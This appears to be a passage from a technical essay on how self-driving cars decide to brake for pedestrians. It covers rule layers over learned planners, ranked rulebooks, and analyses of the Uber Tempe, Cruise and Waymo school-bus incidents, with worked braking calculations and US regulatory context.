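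The car is assumed to speed up just before it brakes because the rule has to allow some delay, since no car can brake instantly, and places no other limit on what the car does during that delay. *Responsibility-Sensitive Safety* (2022), an introduction to the model, explains that full acceleration is therefore the worst case. From 30 metres away, a car that accelerated fully during the half-second delay would overrun the stopping point by 2.9 metres, passing it at 4.8 m/s. If it kept its speed instead, it would stop with 0.9 metres to spare.

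The result depends heavily on the chosen values.

| Change to the assumptions | Distance required at 13.4 m/s |
| --- | --- |
| None | 32.9 m |
| No acceleration during the response time | 29.1 m |
| Response time of 1 s | 44.0 m |
| Braking at 3 m/s², for a wet road | 41.5 m |
| Braking at 8 m/s² | 19.9 m |

If the designer assumes strong brakes, the layer rarely interferes, but it brakes late and hard, and on a wet road it may not stop the car in time. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues acknowledge this trade-off between safety and usefulness and want regulators to set the assumed values.

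The car is guaranteed to stop before a stationary obstacle if it starts outside the required distance and always begins braking within the response time once it gets too close. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues prove a similar guarantee for moving cars by induction, going from each safe moment to the next. *Slow Down, Move Over* (2023) restates the rules as formal models, with safety theorems for cars driving in the same direction and towards each other.

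Like the required deceleration, the rule is monotonic in speed and free distance, so neither a higher speed nor a shorter free distance can turn a failed plan into an acceptable one.

For pedestrians, the model adds the distance the person might cover. With a half-second delay and rates of 2 m/s² for speeding up and slowing down, someone standing still could start walking and cover 50 centimetres. For someone running at 10 km/h, Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues give about 15 metres, but the same formula and values give about 5, so the larger figure is probably a mistake.

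### What the green light changes

Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues illustrate the principle that "right of way is given, not taken" with an example very close to the crossing. A car is approaching on green while a pedestrian stands on the pavement at a red light. The car may assume that the pedestrian will stay there, so it can drive at normal speed. If the pedestrian steps out while the car is still at a safe distance, the car must brake.

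As in the earlier calculation with Bayes' rule, the light is evidence about where people will be, and it doesn't reduce the duty to brake for someone already in the road.

Under the model, the car is not responsible for the collision if the pedestrian steps out when the car is already too close. The car should still brake, as another rule in the model requires: "If you can avoid an accident without causing another one, you must do it."

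A collision in Santa Monica in January 2026 shows how much braking can achieve when there isn't room to stop. A child ran out from behind a double-parked SUV near her school, and a Waymo car hit her, causing minor injuries. Blad (2026), in *Schools Flag Safety Incidents As Driverless Cars Enter More Cities*, quotes Waymo's statement that the car braked from about 17 mph to under 6 mph before the impact. At 6 mph, a car has about an eighth of the kinetic energy it has at 17 mph. Waymo also said that, according to its own model, an attentive human driver would have hit her at about 14 mph. Federal investigators are examining how the car was meant to behave in a school zone at drop-off time, including its speed. A stopping rule doesn't cover that, because it only acts once someone is visible. Responsibility-Sensitive Safety has a separate rule about taking care where visibility is limited.

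### When the combined system keeps the right direction

Suppose the learned planner and the rule layer each propose a braking rate, and neither rate ever falls as the pedestrian signal *p* rises. The car applies the harder of the two:

combined braking = max(learned braking, rule braking)

The larger of the two braking proposals can't fall as *p* rises either, because neither proposal falls. As with the gate described earlier, the learned planner has to be monotonic too, because its proposal is the one used whenever the rule's is smaller.

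If a stopping rule replaces the learned plan outright, the car can brake less hard as *p* rises, even if the rule and the planner are both monotonic. In the invented figures below, the rule takes over at *p* = 0.6 and brakes at 3 m/s².

| *p* | Learned braking | Rule braking | Rule replaces plan | Harder of the two |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.3 | 2 | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| 0.5 | 5 | 0 | 5 | 5 |
| 0.7 | 5 | 3 | 3 | 5 |
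| 0.9 | 6 | 3 | 3 | 6 |

With replacement, the car brakes more gently when the system's confidence that someone is there increases. This could matter if the planner is responding to something that the rule layer can't detect. Suppose the detector reports one person 30 metres away and misses another at 20 metres, but an end-to-end planner has detected both from the camera images. Braking at 5 m/s² stops the car in 18 metres. Braking at 3 m/s² stops it just short of the person at 30 metres, but it reaches the nearer one at 7.7 m/s.

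A layer that replaces only plans that fail its checks would normally allow the learned planner's harder braking. But a plan can fail because it brakes too hard. Vitelli and colleagues usually set their acceleration and jerk limits for comfort, below what the car could physically do. If a layer with such limits rejected an emergency stop, it might choose a gentler plan that looked safe according to the detector. To prevent this, the layer should consider only replacements that brake at least as hard as the learned plan.

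Responsibility-Sensitive Safety avoids the problem by setting limits instead of choosing plans. For each nearby road user, it sets an upper limit on the car's acceleration, which is negative when the car has to brake, and the car obeys the lowest limit. Adding another pedestrian can lower that limit but never raise it. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues point out that this works because no rule requires the car to speed up. A rule requiring the car to accelerate whenever someone approached fast from behind could conflict with the rule about the person ahead. They therefore make the driver behind responsible for keeping a safe distance.

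The same test applies to Nvidia's two parallel stacks. An arbitration layer that picks one of two paths is a form of replacement, so it keeps the right direction only if it never picks the path with weaker braking when both stacks are responding to a hazard. Steering complicates the comparison because one plan might steer around the person while the other brakes in a straight line. A designer can't simply combine the steering of one with the braking of the other, because hard braking leaves the tyres less grip for turning.

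A limit can also be built into the network. Brosowsky's 2023 doctoral thesis, *Constrained Neural Networks for Safety-Critical Environments*, adds a final layer that can only produce outputs from a permitted set. If the permitted accelerations run from −8 to −4 m/s², for example, the network outputs weights for averaging the two ends. Weights of one quarter and three quarters give −5 m/s², and no weights give braking below 4 m/s². Brosowsky used this for a controller that follows another vehicle, with limits derived from Responsibility-Sensitive Safety, and trained the controller by reinforcement learning with the limits in place. The network can then learn to drive well within them, whereas a planner with a separate layer may keep producing plans that the layer rejects. However, a designer cannot add the rule to a finished planner this way. Researchers guided Alpamayo-1.5 while it generated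 a path, a method that can work with a finished planner but gives no guarantee.

### What SafetyNet's rule layer changed

Vitelli and colleagues trained their planner on 300 hours of human driving and tested it in simulation on another 80 hours, with and without the rule layer. The table shows events per 1,000 miles.

| Event | Planner alone | With rule layer | Change |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Collision | 91.5 | 4.6 | −95% |
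| Close call | 74.5 | 45.0 | −40% |
| Uncomfortable braking | 312.8 | 24.2 | −92% |
| Passive driving | 213.9 | 277.0 | +29.5% |

Driving counts as passive when the car has fallen behind the human driver in the recording and is more than 5 m/s slower. The layer prevented about 87 collisions per 1,000 miles and added about 63 passive events, which is an excellent tradeoff.

A better planner would probably make the tradeoff worse. If a planner had one collision per million miles and the layer still added 63 passive events per 1,000 miles, the layer would cause about 63,000 passive events for each collision it could prevent. The true number should be lower, since a better planner would also fail fewer checks. But the benefit SafetyNet's layer showed with a weak planner in 2021 is weak evidence of its benefit with a strong one.

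The collision figures aren't real accident rates either, because a "collision" included passing within 5 centimetres of anything, and the simulated road users could change their speed but not their path. Even with the layer, the car had one such event about every 217 miles. Vitelli and colleagues traced most of the remaining failures to two gaps. The layer didn't limit how close the car could get to the edge of its lane, and it didn't fully allow for errors in predicting what others would do. In one case, the car was near the dividing line when an oncoming vehicle suddenly changed speed, and the replacement plan left too little room.

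More training data improved the planner only slowly, and its collision rate remained high. With the rule layer added, safety events were close to zero even for planners trained on less than 50 hours of driving, so the rules provided most of the safety in these tests. However, Vitelli and colleagues give no separate figures for pedestrians, and many of the planner's mistakes were of other kinds, such as cutting corners or treating a bus as car-sized.

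They then drove more than 150 miles in central San Francisco with safety drivers on board. The layer was in control for about 7.9% of the driving time. That is far more than occasional emergency stops would take, so the layer itself has to drive reasonably well.

There is less public evidence about the checking layers on current end-to-end models. Without intervention figures from Waymo, for example, outsiders can't tell whether its layer rarely has to act or is responsible for much of the system's safety, as SafetyNet's was.

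### Ranked rules

Once a layer has more than one rule, two of them can conflict. *Liability, Ethics, and Culture-Aware Behavior Specification using Rulebooks* (Censi, Slutsky and colleagues, 2019) describes how the self-driving company nuTonomy handled this. Each rule gives every possible outcome a score for how badly it breaks the rule, with zero for full compliance. A rulebook ranks the rules. One outcome is at least as good as another if, for every rule that it breaks more badly, it does better on some higher-ranked rule. When the ranking puts all the rules in a single line, this is the lexicographic order described earlier.

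Unlike the absolute bans discussed earlier, a rulebook scores how badly each plan breaks a rule, so it can still rank the plans when all of them break one. Censi and colleagues suggest scoring a collision with a person by the kinetic energy transferred to that person. The invented example below uses impact speed instead and gives a comfort limit of 4 m/s² lower priority.

| Plan | Impact speed with 15 m free | Impact speed with 5 m free | Braking above the comfort limit |
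| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Keep driving | 13.4 m/s | 13.4 m/s | 0 |
| Brake at 4 m/s² | 7.7 m/s | 11.8 m/s | 0 |
| Brake at 7 m/s² | 0 | 10.5 m/s | 3 m/s² |
| Brake at 9 m/s² | 0 | 9.5 m/s | 5 m/s² |

With 15 metres free, the two plans that brake hardest both avoid a collision, so the comfort rule selects the gentler one and the car brakes at 7 m/s². With 5 metres free, no plan avoids a collision, so the car brakes at 9 m/s² because that gives the lowest impact speed. Training with ranked constraints can produce similar behaviour, but a rulebook applies the ranking to each decision as the car drives.

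Under a strict ranking, any improvement on a higher rule, however small, outweighs every lower rule, so a car might swerve across two lanes to pass a pedestrian at 6 metres instead of 5. Censi and colleagues avoid this in their rule for passing a parked vehicle, which gives a score of zero once the gap exceeds a set clearance, so the lower rules decide beyond that point. A rule about pedestrians would need the same kind of cut-off for very low values of *p*. *Rule-based Optimal Control for Autonomous Driving* (2021), which uses rulebooks to calculate a car's controls, includes keeping clear of pedestrians among its example rules.

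How the rules are ranked can change which vehicle the car hits. In one of Censi and colleagues' simulations, two vehicles suddenly appear 12 metres ahead, one in each lane, while the car is travelling at 9.5 m/s. The car can brake at no more than 3.5 m/s², so it needs 12.9 metres to stop and can't avoid a collision. With a single rule against collisions, it swerves into the opposite lane, because that gives it more distance to slow down. When a rule against at-fault collisions ranks higher, it stays in its lane and hits the vehicle there at a higher speed.

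That ranking would be troubling at the crossing, because someone who walks out on red may be legally at fault. A car that put fault first might hit them to avoid a mild collision with a parked car. Censi and colleagues put human safety at the top of their example hierarchy, which would prevent this. They argue that public debate and regulation should settle the rankings that concern safety and liability, rather than engineers alone.

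They also show that a designer can safely add a new rule at the bottom of a rulebook, where it only breaks ties. A new rule higher up may reverse correct decisions made under the old rulebook.

### Rules that set a stopped car moving

On 2 October 2023 in San Francisco, a human driver hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless taxi run by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The taxi braked, hit her and stopped. It then pulled towards the side of the road with her underneath, dragging her about 20 feet (6 metres). In its recall report, Cruise told the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US vehicle safety regulator, that the software had misclassified the crash as a side impact. The taxi therefore tried to move out of traffic when it should have stayed where it was.

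Pulling over after a minor crash is usually sensible, since a car stopped in a live lane may cause another collision. The rule was dangerous here because it depended on the car classifying the crash correctly. A stricter rule would keep the car still after any collision with a possible pedestrian until someone had confirmed that nobody was underneath, though this would sometimes block a road unnecessarily.

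American drivers generally have to stay stopped while a school bus has its red lights flashing or its stop arm out. Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) covers 3,067 vehicles, some of which also drove on too early after stopping or starting to stop for such a bus. The software was designed to keep the car from blocking priority vehicles, such as buses, and in some cases it moved the car on because it detected that it might be blocking the school bus or another priority vehicle.

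Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues warned about this kind of conflict, in which one rule requires a car to stay still and another requires it to move. To fix it, Waymo changed the priority so that getting out of the way no longer came before staying stopped for the bus.

The features had been there for some time without causing this behaviour. According to Waymo, it began with a software release of 20 August 2025 that changed how the system predicted other road users' actions. That change exposed a bad ranking in another part of the system. The recall report doesn't identify which parts of the software were learned and which were hand-written, so it isn't evidence for or against either approach. It does show that a rule meant to hold regardless of other signals needs retesting whenever its inputs change, even if the rule itself stays the same.

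Waymo knew of 12 citations and no collisions linked to the fault, and finished installing the fix on 17 November 2025. In January 2026, CBS News' *NTSB opens investigation into Waymo robotaxis for improperly passing school buses* reported at least two dozen violations in Austin, at least four of them since the fix. Blad reports that Atlanta's schools had recorded nine since May 2025, a period that began before the faulty release.

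The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) describes one of the later cases in *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026). On 12 January, an empty Waymo car in Austin was the first vehicle to stop for a bus picking up students. The car's software then sent a remote assistant in Michigan the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" The assistant answered "No", and the car drove past while the stop arms were still out. Five other vehicles also passed the bus. The NTSB has not yet determined the probable cause.

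In that sequence, the car first took the right action, then took the wrong one after a single wrong answer. Under a strict override, a remote assistant could tell the car to stop but could never release it while the car's own sensors still detected an active stop signal. But remote assistants are there partly to rescue cars that have stopped for no good reason, and this rule could leave a car stuck in the road after a false detection. A compromise would be to require stronger evidence for moving than for staying still, such as a second person's answer or several seconds without a detected signal.

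In November 2026, NHTSA opened a new inquiry into 2,895 Waymo vehicles (Claims Journal, *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations*, 2026). The inquiry concerns whether the recall worked (Chen, *NHTSA investigates if Waymo robotaxis are still running school bus stop signs*, 2026). *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the* (Bot Mutiny, 2026), a blog post that quotes the agency's filing, reports that "a majority" of the incidents NHTSA had identified came after the fix. Waymo replied that it had received no citations since March.

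The fix may have reduced the rate of incidents even though most of them came after it. The faulty release was in wide use for about two months, while nearly a year passed between the fix and the new inquiry. If there had been 10 incidents a month before the fix and 3 a month afterwards, most would still have come after it. But the later incidents suggest that the fix was incomplete, or that something other than the fault in the recall report could also lead a car to pass a stopped bus. NHTSA hasn't yet reached a finding on either point.

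### How many rules a layer needs

The usual objection to fixed rules is that nobody can write one for every situation. Censi and colleagues give this some support. They report that the software nuTonomy ran in a limited area had about 15 rules, and estimate that covering all the rules in Massachusetts or Singapore would take about 200, including one against scaring farm animals. Vitelli and colleagues make a related point about hand-written planners, which need new terms or weights for each kind of situation and don't improve with data.

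The reply is that a rule layer only has to recognise a few kinds of unacceptable plan, not describe good driving, and the learned planner can deal with the rest. Vitelli and colleagues argue that a rule against hitting obstacles takes far less engineering than a formula that balances comfort, safety and progress as a human would. A broad rule such as "stop for anything solid in the path" also covers a deer or a fallen ladder without naming either, as long as the detector reports them.

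The reply is convincing for rules that make a car brake, but less so for rules that make it move. Braking rules combine easily because the car can obey the strictest one. The Cruise car and the recalled Waymo cars had stopped, or were stopping, and then moved because of another rule that was reasonable in most situations, so their failures didn't come from lacking a rule about stopping. Adding more rules that make a car move would create more pairs that could conflict, and 200 rules make 19,900 pairs.

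A layer that can only add braking avoids those conflicts, but it will sometimes stop a car in a dangerous place, such as the railway crossing in the earlier example. The designer then has to write an exception that lets the car drive on, and rank it above the stopping rule. Such exceptions should be few and narrow. Each one needs testing in scenes where its inputs are wrong, because a false report of a train could make the car drive towards a person on the crossing.

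## Missed pedestrians and false stops

Every guarantee described so far depends on the pedestrian signal *p*. If the detector outputs *p* = 0 while someone is on the crossing, the monotonic constraint, the gate and the fixed rule layer all treat the road as empty. An end-to-end planner that also receives the camera images might still brake, but the constraint doesn't require it to.

Suppose a detector misses 2% of the people in the car's path until it is too late to stop, and a learned planner fails to stop for 5% of the people the detector reports. Together, they fail to stop the car for 6.9% of the people in its path. A perfect override would remove the planner's failures and leave the 2%, which only better detection can reduce.

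### Why the constraint can't apply to pixels

The decision has two steps. A detector *D* turns an image *x* into a signal *p* = *D*(*x*), and the model then turns *p* and the other inputs *r* into a score *s*(*p*, *r*). The constraint covers only the second step, because pixels have no order from "less pedestrian" to "more pedestrian".

A pedestrian can make part of an image brighter, as a white shoe does on a dark road, or darker, as a dark coat does against a lit wall. If an engineer forced *D* to rise with brightness, the detector would respond to the shoe, but also to every headlight and wet patch of road, and the coat would lower *p*.

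An engineer can still put two images in order if they show the same scene with and without a person. Matched pairs use this ordering, but they test the detector only on the scenes they include. A proof would need a mathematical definition of every way a person can appear in an image, and nobody has one. The detector therefore has to learn what a person looks like from labelled examples, and it makes mistakes.

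### The Tempe collision

On the evening of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car in Tempe, Arizona, hit and killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across the road, away from any crosswalk. The road was dry and had street lights. The car was driving itself at about 44 mph, with an operator in the driver's seat meant to take over in an emergency. The NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) reconstructs how the software interpreted her in the last few seconds before the crash.

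The last column below applies the formula for required deceleration to the recorded speeds and to distances estimated from the same timeline.

| Time before impact | Label | Predicted movement | Braking needed to stop |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 5.6 s | Vehicle | None, outside the car's path | 1.8 m/s² |
| 5.2 s | Other | Stationary, outside the path | 2.0 m/s² |
| 4.2 s | Vehicle | Stationary, outside the path | 2.5 m/s² |
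| 3.9 s | Vehicle | Driving along the next lane | 2.7 m/s² |
| 3.8 to 2.7 s | Vehicle and other, alternating | Stationary or along the next lane | 2.8 to 3.9 m/s² |
| 2.6 s | Bicycle | Stationary, outside the path | 4.0 m/s² |
| 2.5 s | Bicycle | Riding along the next lane | 4.2 m/s² |
| 1.5 s | Other | Stationary, partly in the path | 6.8 m/s² |
| 1.2 s | Bicycle | In the car's lane | 8.4 m/s² |

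The sensors detected her early enough for a gentle stop, but the software never labelled her a pedestrian. Each time the label changed, the software discarded her earlier positions and treated her as a new object. It could not calculate a speed from one position, so it usually predicted that she would stay where she was. When it labelled her a vehicle or a bicycle for a little longer, it predicted that she would travel along the lane, as those normally do, although she was walking across it.

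The correct label might not have been enough, because the software did not predict by default that pedestrians would cross away from a crosswalk. It could predict a crossing from someone's movement, but only while it kept labelling them a pedestrian.

At 1.5 seconds before impact, the software planned to steer around the pedestrian. By 1.2 seconds that was no longer possible, and the software detected an emergency, which Uber defined as needing to brake harder than 7 m/s² or to change the braking faster than 5 m/s³. In an emergency, the software held back braking for one second while it checked the hazard and gave the operator time to act. Uber called this "action suppression" and told the NTSB it was worried about false alarms causing extreme manoeuvres. The operator received no alert when the one-second delay began.

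After that second, the car would brake as hard as its limits allowed if this could still prevent the collision. Otherwise it would sound an alert and slow down gradually. With 0.2 seconds left, it sounded the alert and began to slow down, and it hit her at about 39 mph.

The NTSB named the operator's failure to watch the road as the probable cause. She had been streaming a video on her phone. It listed Uber's weak risk assessment and poor supervision of operators among the contributing factors. An attentive driver could have avoided the collision by braking fully as late as about two seconds before impact.

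### What a constraint would have changed

A monotonic constraint on *p* would not have affected the changing labels. If *p* meant "pedestrian in the path", it would presumably have been zero throughout, so an override on *p* would have had no effect either.

Passing on probabilities instead of a single label might have helped. If a classifier gives an object a 40% chance of being a vehicle, 30% of being a bicycle and 30% of being a pedestrian, a system that passes on only "vehicle" loses the 30% chance of a pedestrian. But a *p* of 0.3 would still have depended on where the software predicted the pedestrian was going, and until 1.5 seconds before impact it placed her outside the car's path.

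The broader definition suggested earlier, "in the path or able to reach it before the car has passed", would have included her sooner. With 3.9 seconds left she had just entered the next lane, and a person walking at 1.4 m/s covers about 5.5 metres in that time. But nearly every car in the next lane could reach the path too, and a system that braked for all of them would be useless in traffic. To distinguish her from those cars, the software needed her direction of movement, which it had to compute from the positions it had discarded.

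Uber later changed the software to keep an object's earlier positions when its label changes, and to allow for pedestrians crossing anywhere. In Uber's own simulation of the crash, the new version recognised the pedestrian 88 metres away, began braking more than four seconds before the original impact and avoided the collision. The result is encouraging, but Uber's engineers had already studied this crash before the test.

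The braking rule, however, broke monotonicity. At 43 mph, the car could stop in about 40 metres without exceeding its two braking limits. For an obstacle slightly further away, it could immediately brake as hard as necessary. But the pedestrian was only about 22 metres away when the software detected the emergency, and the software held back braking, then planned a gentle slowdown. A shorter distance therefore led to weaker braking. A constraint on the free distance *d* would have forbidden this, but one on *p* alone would not.

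This fault was in a rule that people wrote, so a designer should check hand-written rules for monotonicity as well as learned models.

Removing the fault would not necessarily have prevented the collision. If the car had started braking 1.2 seconds before impact, it would still have hit her at about 35 mph, because the limit of 5 m/s³ would have made the braking build up too slowly. With the limit of 20 m/s³ that Uber adopted afterwards, the car would have hit her at roughly 23 mph, with about a third of the energy of the actual impact. Police measured the car's full braking at about 9 m/s² in tests. At that rate it could barely have stopped within 22 metres, and a delay of a tenth of a second would have used up the spare distance.

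These estimates treat her as stationary, but even a small loss of speed can give a moving person time to get clear. Volvo, which made the car, simulated how its own emergency braking system would have responded. Braking would have started 1.4 seconds before impact, only 0.2 seconds earlier than Uber's software recognised the emergency. In the simulation, the car avoided her in 17 of 20 variations of her movement, because slowing down gave her time to pass, and hit her at less than 10 mph in the other three. Volvo assumed perfect sensors, but Thatcham Research, a British organisation, repeated the situation on a test track with a dummy, and the car avoided the dummy or slowed significantly.

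Uber had switched that system off during automated driving because the two systems' radars could interfere and the brakes had no mechanism for prioritizing one system's command over the other's. After the crash, Uber changed its radar frequencies and worked with Volvo to set that priority. The two systems now run together, much like the learned planner and fixed rule layer described earlier.

Uber's cars had driven that route about 50,000 times before the crash. Operators said they regularly encountered people crossing away from crosswalks, so the situation was foreseeable.

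### Darkness, hidden people and children

At Tempe, radar first detected the woman 5.6 seconds before impact, and lidar detected her at 5.2 seconds. In the forward camera's recording, she becomes visible only about two seconds before impact, first her white shoes and then the bicycle's wheel rims. By then the car was about 38 metres away and needed to brake at more than 5 m/s² to stop in time. The NTSB notes that a second camera's footage looked darker than the road did to investigators who visited at night, so the recordings may understate what a person could have seen. They still show why a camera alone can leave much less time to react than a camera with radar and lidar.

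Preliminary tests of 2025 car models found they had trouble consistently avoiding contact at high speed and in low light, according to NHTSA's press release of 24 November 2026, *Trump’s Transportation Department Extends Automatic Emergency Braking Mandate by Two Years*. The release gives no failure rates and doesn't separate pedestrians from vehicles. The tests covered the whole system, so a failure could come from the detector, the decision to brake or the brakes.

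A standard detector found 99.3% of the people and cars in Theodoridis and colleagues' edited pictures. Those people and cars were all within two seconds' travel of a car moving at 40 km/h or less, so they were at most 22 metres away. The result gives little evidence of how well the detector would find a person 50 metres away at night.

Children are harder to detect at a distance because they take up less of the image. A child 1.1 metres tall at 50 metres looks as tall as a 1.75-metre adult at about 80 metres. If height in the image were all that mattered, a detector reliable for adults up to 60 metres away would be reliable for that child only up to 38 metres. A car at 30 mph could still stop comfortably within that distance, but at 45 mph it would have to brake at more than 5 m/s².

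A parked van can hide a child completely, so that even a perfect detector can't detect them. If the child runs out at 3 m/s from 1.5 metres to the side of the car's path, they reach the path in half a second. At 13.4 m/s, the car travels 6.7 metres in that time. In this case, the car's speed before the child appears matters more than the detector.

Gauerhof and colleagues designed their system for daylight only. They also required the training images to include a "sufficient range" of pedestrian ages, sizes, distances and hidden body parts, which leaves an engineer to judge how many examples are enough. An average detection rate can't show whether there are enough, because good results for adults in daylight can hide poor results for children at dusk.

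### How often a false alarm stops the car

A detector that processes 10 images a second handles 36,000 an hour. If it raises one false alarm per 100,000 images, that is 0.36 false alarms an hour, or about one every 2.8 hours. If every false alarm stopped the car, a fleet of 1,000 cars driving 10 hours a day would make 3,600 false stops daily. An error rate of 0.001% per image is therefore much too high for a rule that stops the car because of a single image.

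The usual way to reduce false stops is to brake only after several images in a row show a pedestrian. If errors in different images were independent, the chance of three in a row would be one in 10¹⁵, and a car that required three detections would make a false stop about once in three million years of driving. Waiting for two more images delays braking by 0.2 seconds, in which the car travels 2.7 metres.

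But the errors are not independent, because a poster that looks like a person in one image will probably look like one in the next. Confirmation therefore filters out flickering noise much better than it filters out posters. Suppose that false alarms still start at a rate of 0.36 an hour, and that each has a 90% chance of continuing into the following image. Then 81% of them last for at least three images, and the car still makes 0.29 false stops an hour. With a 50% chance of continuing, the rate falls to 0.09.

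Requiring several detections in a row also delays the response to real people. If the detector misses a pedestrian in one image in five, the most that Gauerhof and colleagues allowed, and the misses are independent, a car that needs three detections in a row waits an average of 4.8 images. Requiring three detections in any five successive images reduces this to about 3.8, because one miss no longer resets the count. The software at Tempe had a much more serious loss of information, because it reset its record of where the pedestrian had been each time it changed her label.

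The car can brake gently on the first detection, while it waits for later images to confirm it, and brake harder once they do. A false alarm that lasts for one image then causes only a slight slowdown.

### Calibration and the choice of threshold

A detector is calibrated if its confidence matches how often it is right. For example, a person should be in the path for 70% of its 0.7 readings. An engineer can check this by grouping similar readings and counting how many were correct. If only 1,300 of 10,000 readings near 0.7 came from real people, those readings should count as 0.13.

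An engineer can correct the readings with a curve fitted to such counts. If the curve never falls, raising the raw reading never lowers the corrected *p*, so a score that is monotonic in *p* is also monotonic in the raw reading.

The training data can make this step necessary. Gauerhof and colleagues require comparable numbers of examples for each relevant class and feature, so that the detector also learns the rare ones. This may improve detection, but it can make raw readings far too high for ordinary roads, as in the earlier example where half the training scenes included a pedestrian. The engineer should therefore fit the correction to data in which pedestrians appear as often as they do in real driving.

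A pedestrian detector can be well calibrated on average and still be dangerous. Suppose 10% of its readings of 0.1 come from real people, but the share is 5% by day and 25% at night, and three quarters of these readings occur by day. A car that stops only for readings above 0.15 would drive on at night despite a one-in-four chance that a person is there. Calibrating the detector separately for day and night would fix this.

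Very low probabilities, such as the earlier stopping threshold of 0.1%, are also hard to check. In 10,000 readings of 0.1%, an engineer would expect to find about 10 people if the readings were accurate, and about 20 if the true figure were 0.2%. Telling the two apart takes thousands of readings for every kind of road and weather.

With calibration, a designer knows what a threshold means but still has to choose between missed pedestrians and false stops. The invented figures below are for 1,000 hours of driving in which 50 people enter the car's path. The thresholds apply to uncorrected readings.

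| Threshold | People missed | False stops | Total harm if a hit counts as 1,000 false stops | Total harm if a hit counts as 10,000 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.2 | 0.5 | 4,000 | 4,500 | 9,000 |
| 0.5 | 1.5 | 360 | 1,860 | 15,360 |
| 0.8 | 5 | 20 | 5,020 | 50,020 |

If hitting a pedestrian is 1,000 times worse than a false stop, the middle threshold does the least harm. At 10,000 times, the lowest threshold is best, even though the car then makes four false stops an hour. Passengers would not tolerate that for long, so the designer would have to improve the detector. Unlike moving the threshold, adding lidar, for example, could reduce both missed pedestrians and false stops.

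### What false braking costs on the road

False braking can cause a rear-end collision. In May 2023, NHTSA opened an investigation into certain Freightliner lorries, which was still open in November 2026, according to Land Line's news report *NHTSA*. The agency had 18 complaints that the automatic brakes came on with no obstacle ahead, and some of the lorries came to a complete stop in a live lane. Lorry drivers have separately told US regulators about false braking triggered by the shadow of an overpass and guardrails on a bend.

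The eighteen complaints show that the error happens outside the laboratory and can be as severe as an emergency stop. They are not enough to calculate how often it happens, because that also requires the number of miles driven, and many drivers never complain.

According to Uber's records, its test cars had 37 other crashes and incidents while driving themselves between September 2016 and March 2018, and in 25 of them another vehicle hit the test car from behind. The NTSB doesn't attribute these collisions to false braking, and some of the cars may have been waiting in traffic. Still, these collisions are a reason to treat a following car as a risk when a system brakes in a way other drivers don't expect.

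Uber's worry about false alarms was therefore reasonable, even though its solution was not. After Uber removed action suppression, it reported no increase in hard braking for hazards that weren't there. But by then it was testing at no more than 25 mph on a one-mile loop in Pittsburgh, so this result is weak evidence about faster and more varied driving.

### The US rule on automatic emergency braking

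In May 2024, NHTSA issued Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standard 127, which requires automatic emergency braking on new cars and other light vehicles. AftermarketNews' *NHTSA Issues New Standard for Automatic Emergency Braking* reports that a vehicle must brake automatically at any forward speed above 6.2 mph when a collision with a pedestrian or a vehicle ahead is imminent. Perez (2026), in *Feds Want to Delay Critical Automatic Emergency Braking Tech in New Cars*, gives upper limits of 45 mph for pedestrians and 90 mph for vehicles. Within those speeds, the requirement resembles an override because it applies whenever a collision is imminent, whatever the colour of the light.

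The federal standard for automatic emergency braking includes tests for both missed pedestrians and false stops. In track tests at increasing speeds, vehicles must avoid contact with pedestrians and other vehicles. In one test, a pedestrian crosses from behind an obstruction. *Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards; Automatic Emergency Braking Systems for Light Vehicles* (Federal Register, 2024) corrected an error in the original rule's setup for that test. Other tests check for false activation (Jacob, *NHTSA Proposes Delaying Mandatory Automatic Emergency Braking Requirements Until 2031*, 2026). Vehicles must also detect certain faults in their own braking system and warn the driver.

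Tests for false activation are useful because a car that braked constantly would pass every pedestrian test. But track tests can include only a few known triggers, and they can't measure how often a car brakes for no reason in ordinary traffic. To show with 95% confidence that a car makes fewer than one false stop per 1,000 hours, a manufacturer would need about 3,000 hours of varied driving without a false stop.

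The Alliance for Automotive Innovation, a trade group for carmakers, asked a federal appeals court to review the rule. Harris, Cheatum and Brown wrote in *The Road Ahead for FMVSS 127* (April 2026) that the litigation and a freeze under the Trump administration had left carmakers unsure whether, when and in what form the rule would take effect.

On 24 November 2026, NHTSA proposed delaying the mandate's deadlines by two years, from 1 September 2029 to 1 September 2031 for large carmakers and from 2030 to 2032 for small manufacturers. Jacob points out that the existing deadlines stand until the agency issues a final rule, although NHTSA used the word "extends" in its headline. The public has 60 days to comment once the proposal appears in the Federal Register.

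NHTSA argues that the technology has improved less than the agency had expected. In its notice, quoted by Land Line, it worries that carmakers may be unable to certify, and therefore sell, some vehicles. Advocates for Highway and Auto Safety, a campaign group, called the delay unnecessary and said it would put road users at further risk.

If cars can't yet pass the tests in the dark, an early deadline might push carmakers to lower their thresholds and accept more false braking. But those failures are also a reason to want the standard, because people are already crossing roads in front of these cars. NHTSA has asked for data on false braking and its dangers, and good figures would make it much easier to judge how large the risk from false braking is.

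### Three policies on the same cases

The invented cases below compare three ways to respond to *p*. In each case, the car approaches a green light at 13.4 m/s and has 30 metres of free distance.

- **Learned weighting:** the car brakes at 4 m/s² if −1 + 4*p* − 2*g* − 1.5*f* + *c* is above zero. Here *g* and *f* stand for the green light and the following car, as before, and *c* stands for other clues. The model has learned to add 4 when a ball rolls into the road and subtract 2 for a motionless figure at a bus shelter.
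- **Graded response:** the car brakes at 4*p* m/s², so it slows more as *p* rises.
- **Hard stop:** the car brakes at 4 m/s² if *p* is above 0.6 and otherwise drives on.

The last three columns give the car's speed in m/s when it reaches the end of the free distance, assuming *p* stays the same. A zero means the car stopped in time.

| Case | *p* | Learned weighting | Graded response | Hard stop |
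| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Person in clear view | 0.95 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| The same, with a car close behind | 0.95 | 13.4 | 0 | 0 |
| Person in dark clothes at night | 0.4 | 13.4 | 9.1 | 13.4 |
| Ball rolls out, hidden child follows | 0.05 | 0 | 12.9 | 13.4 |
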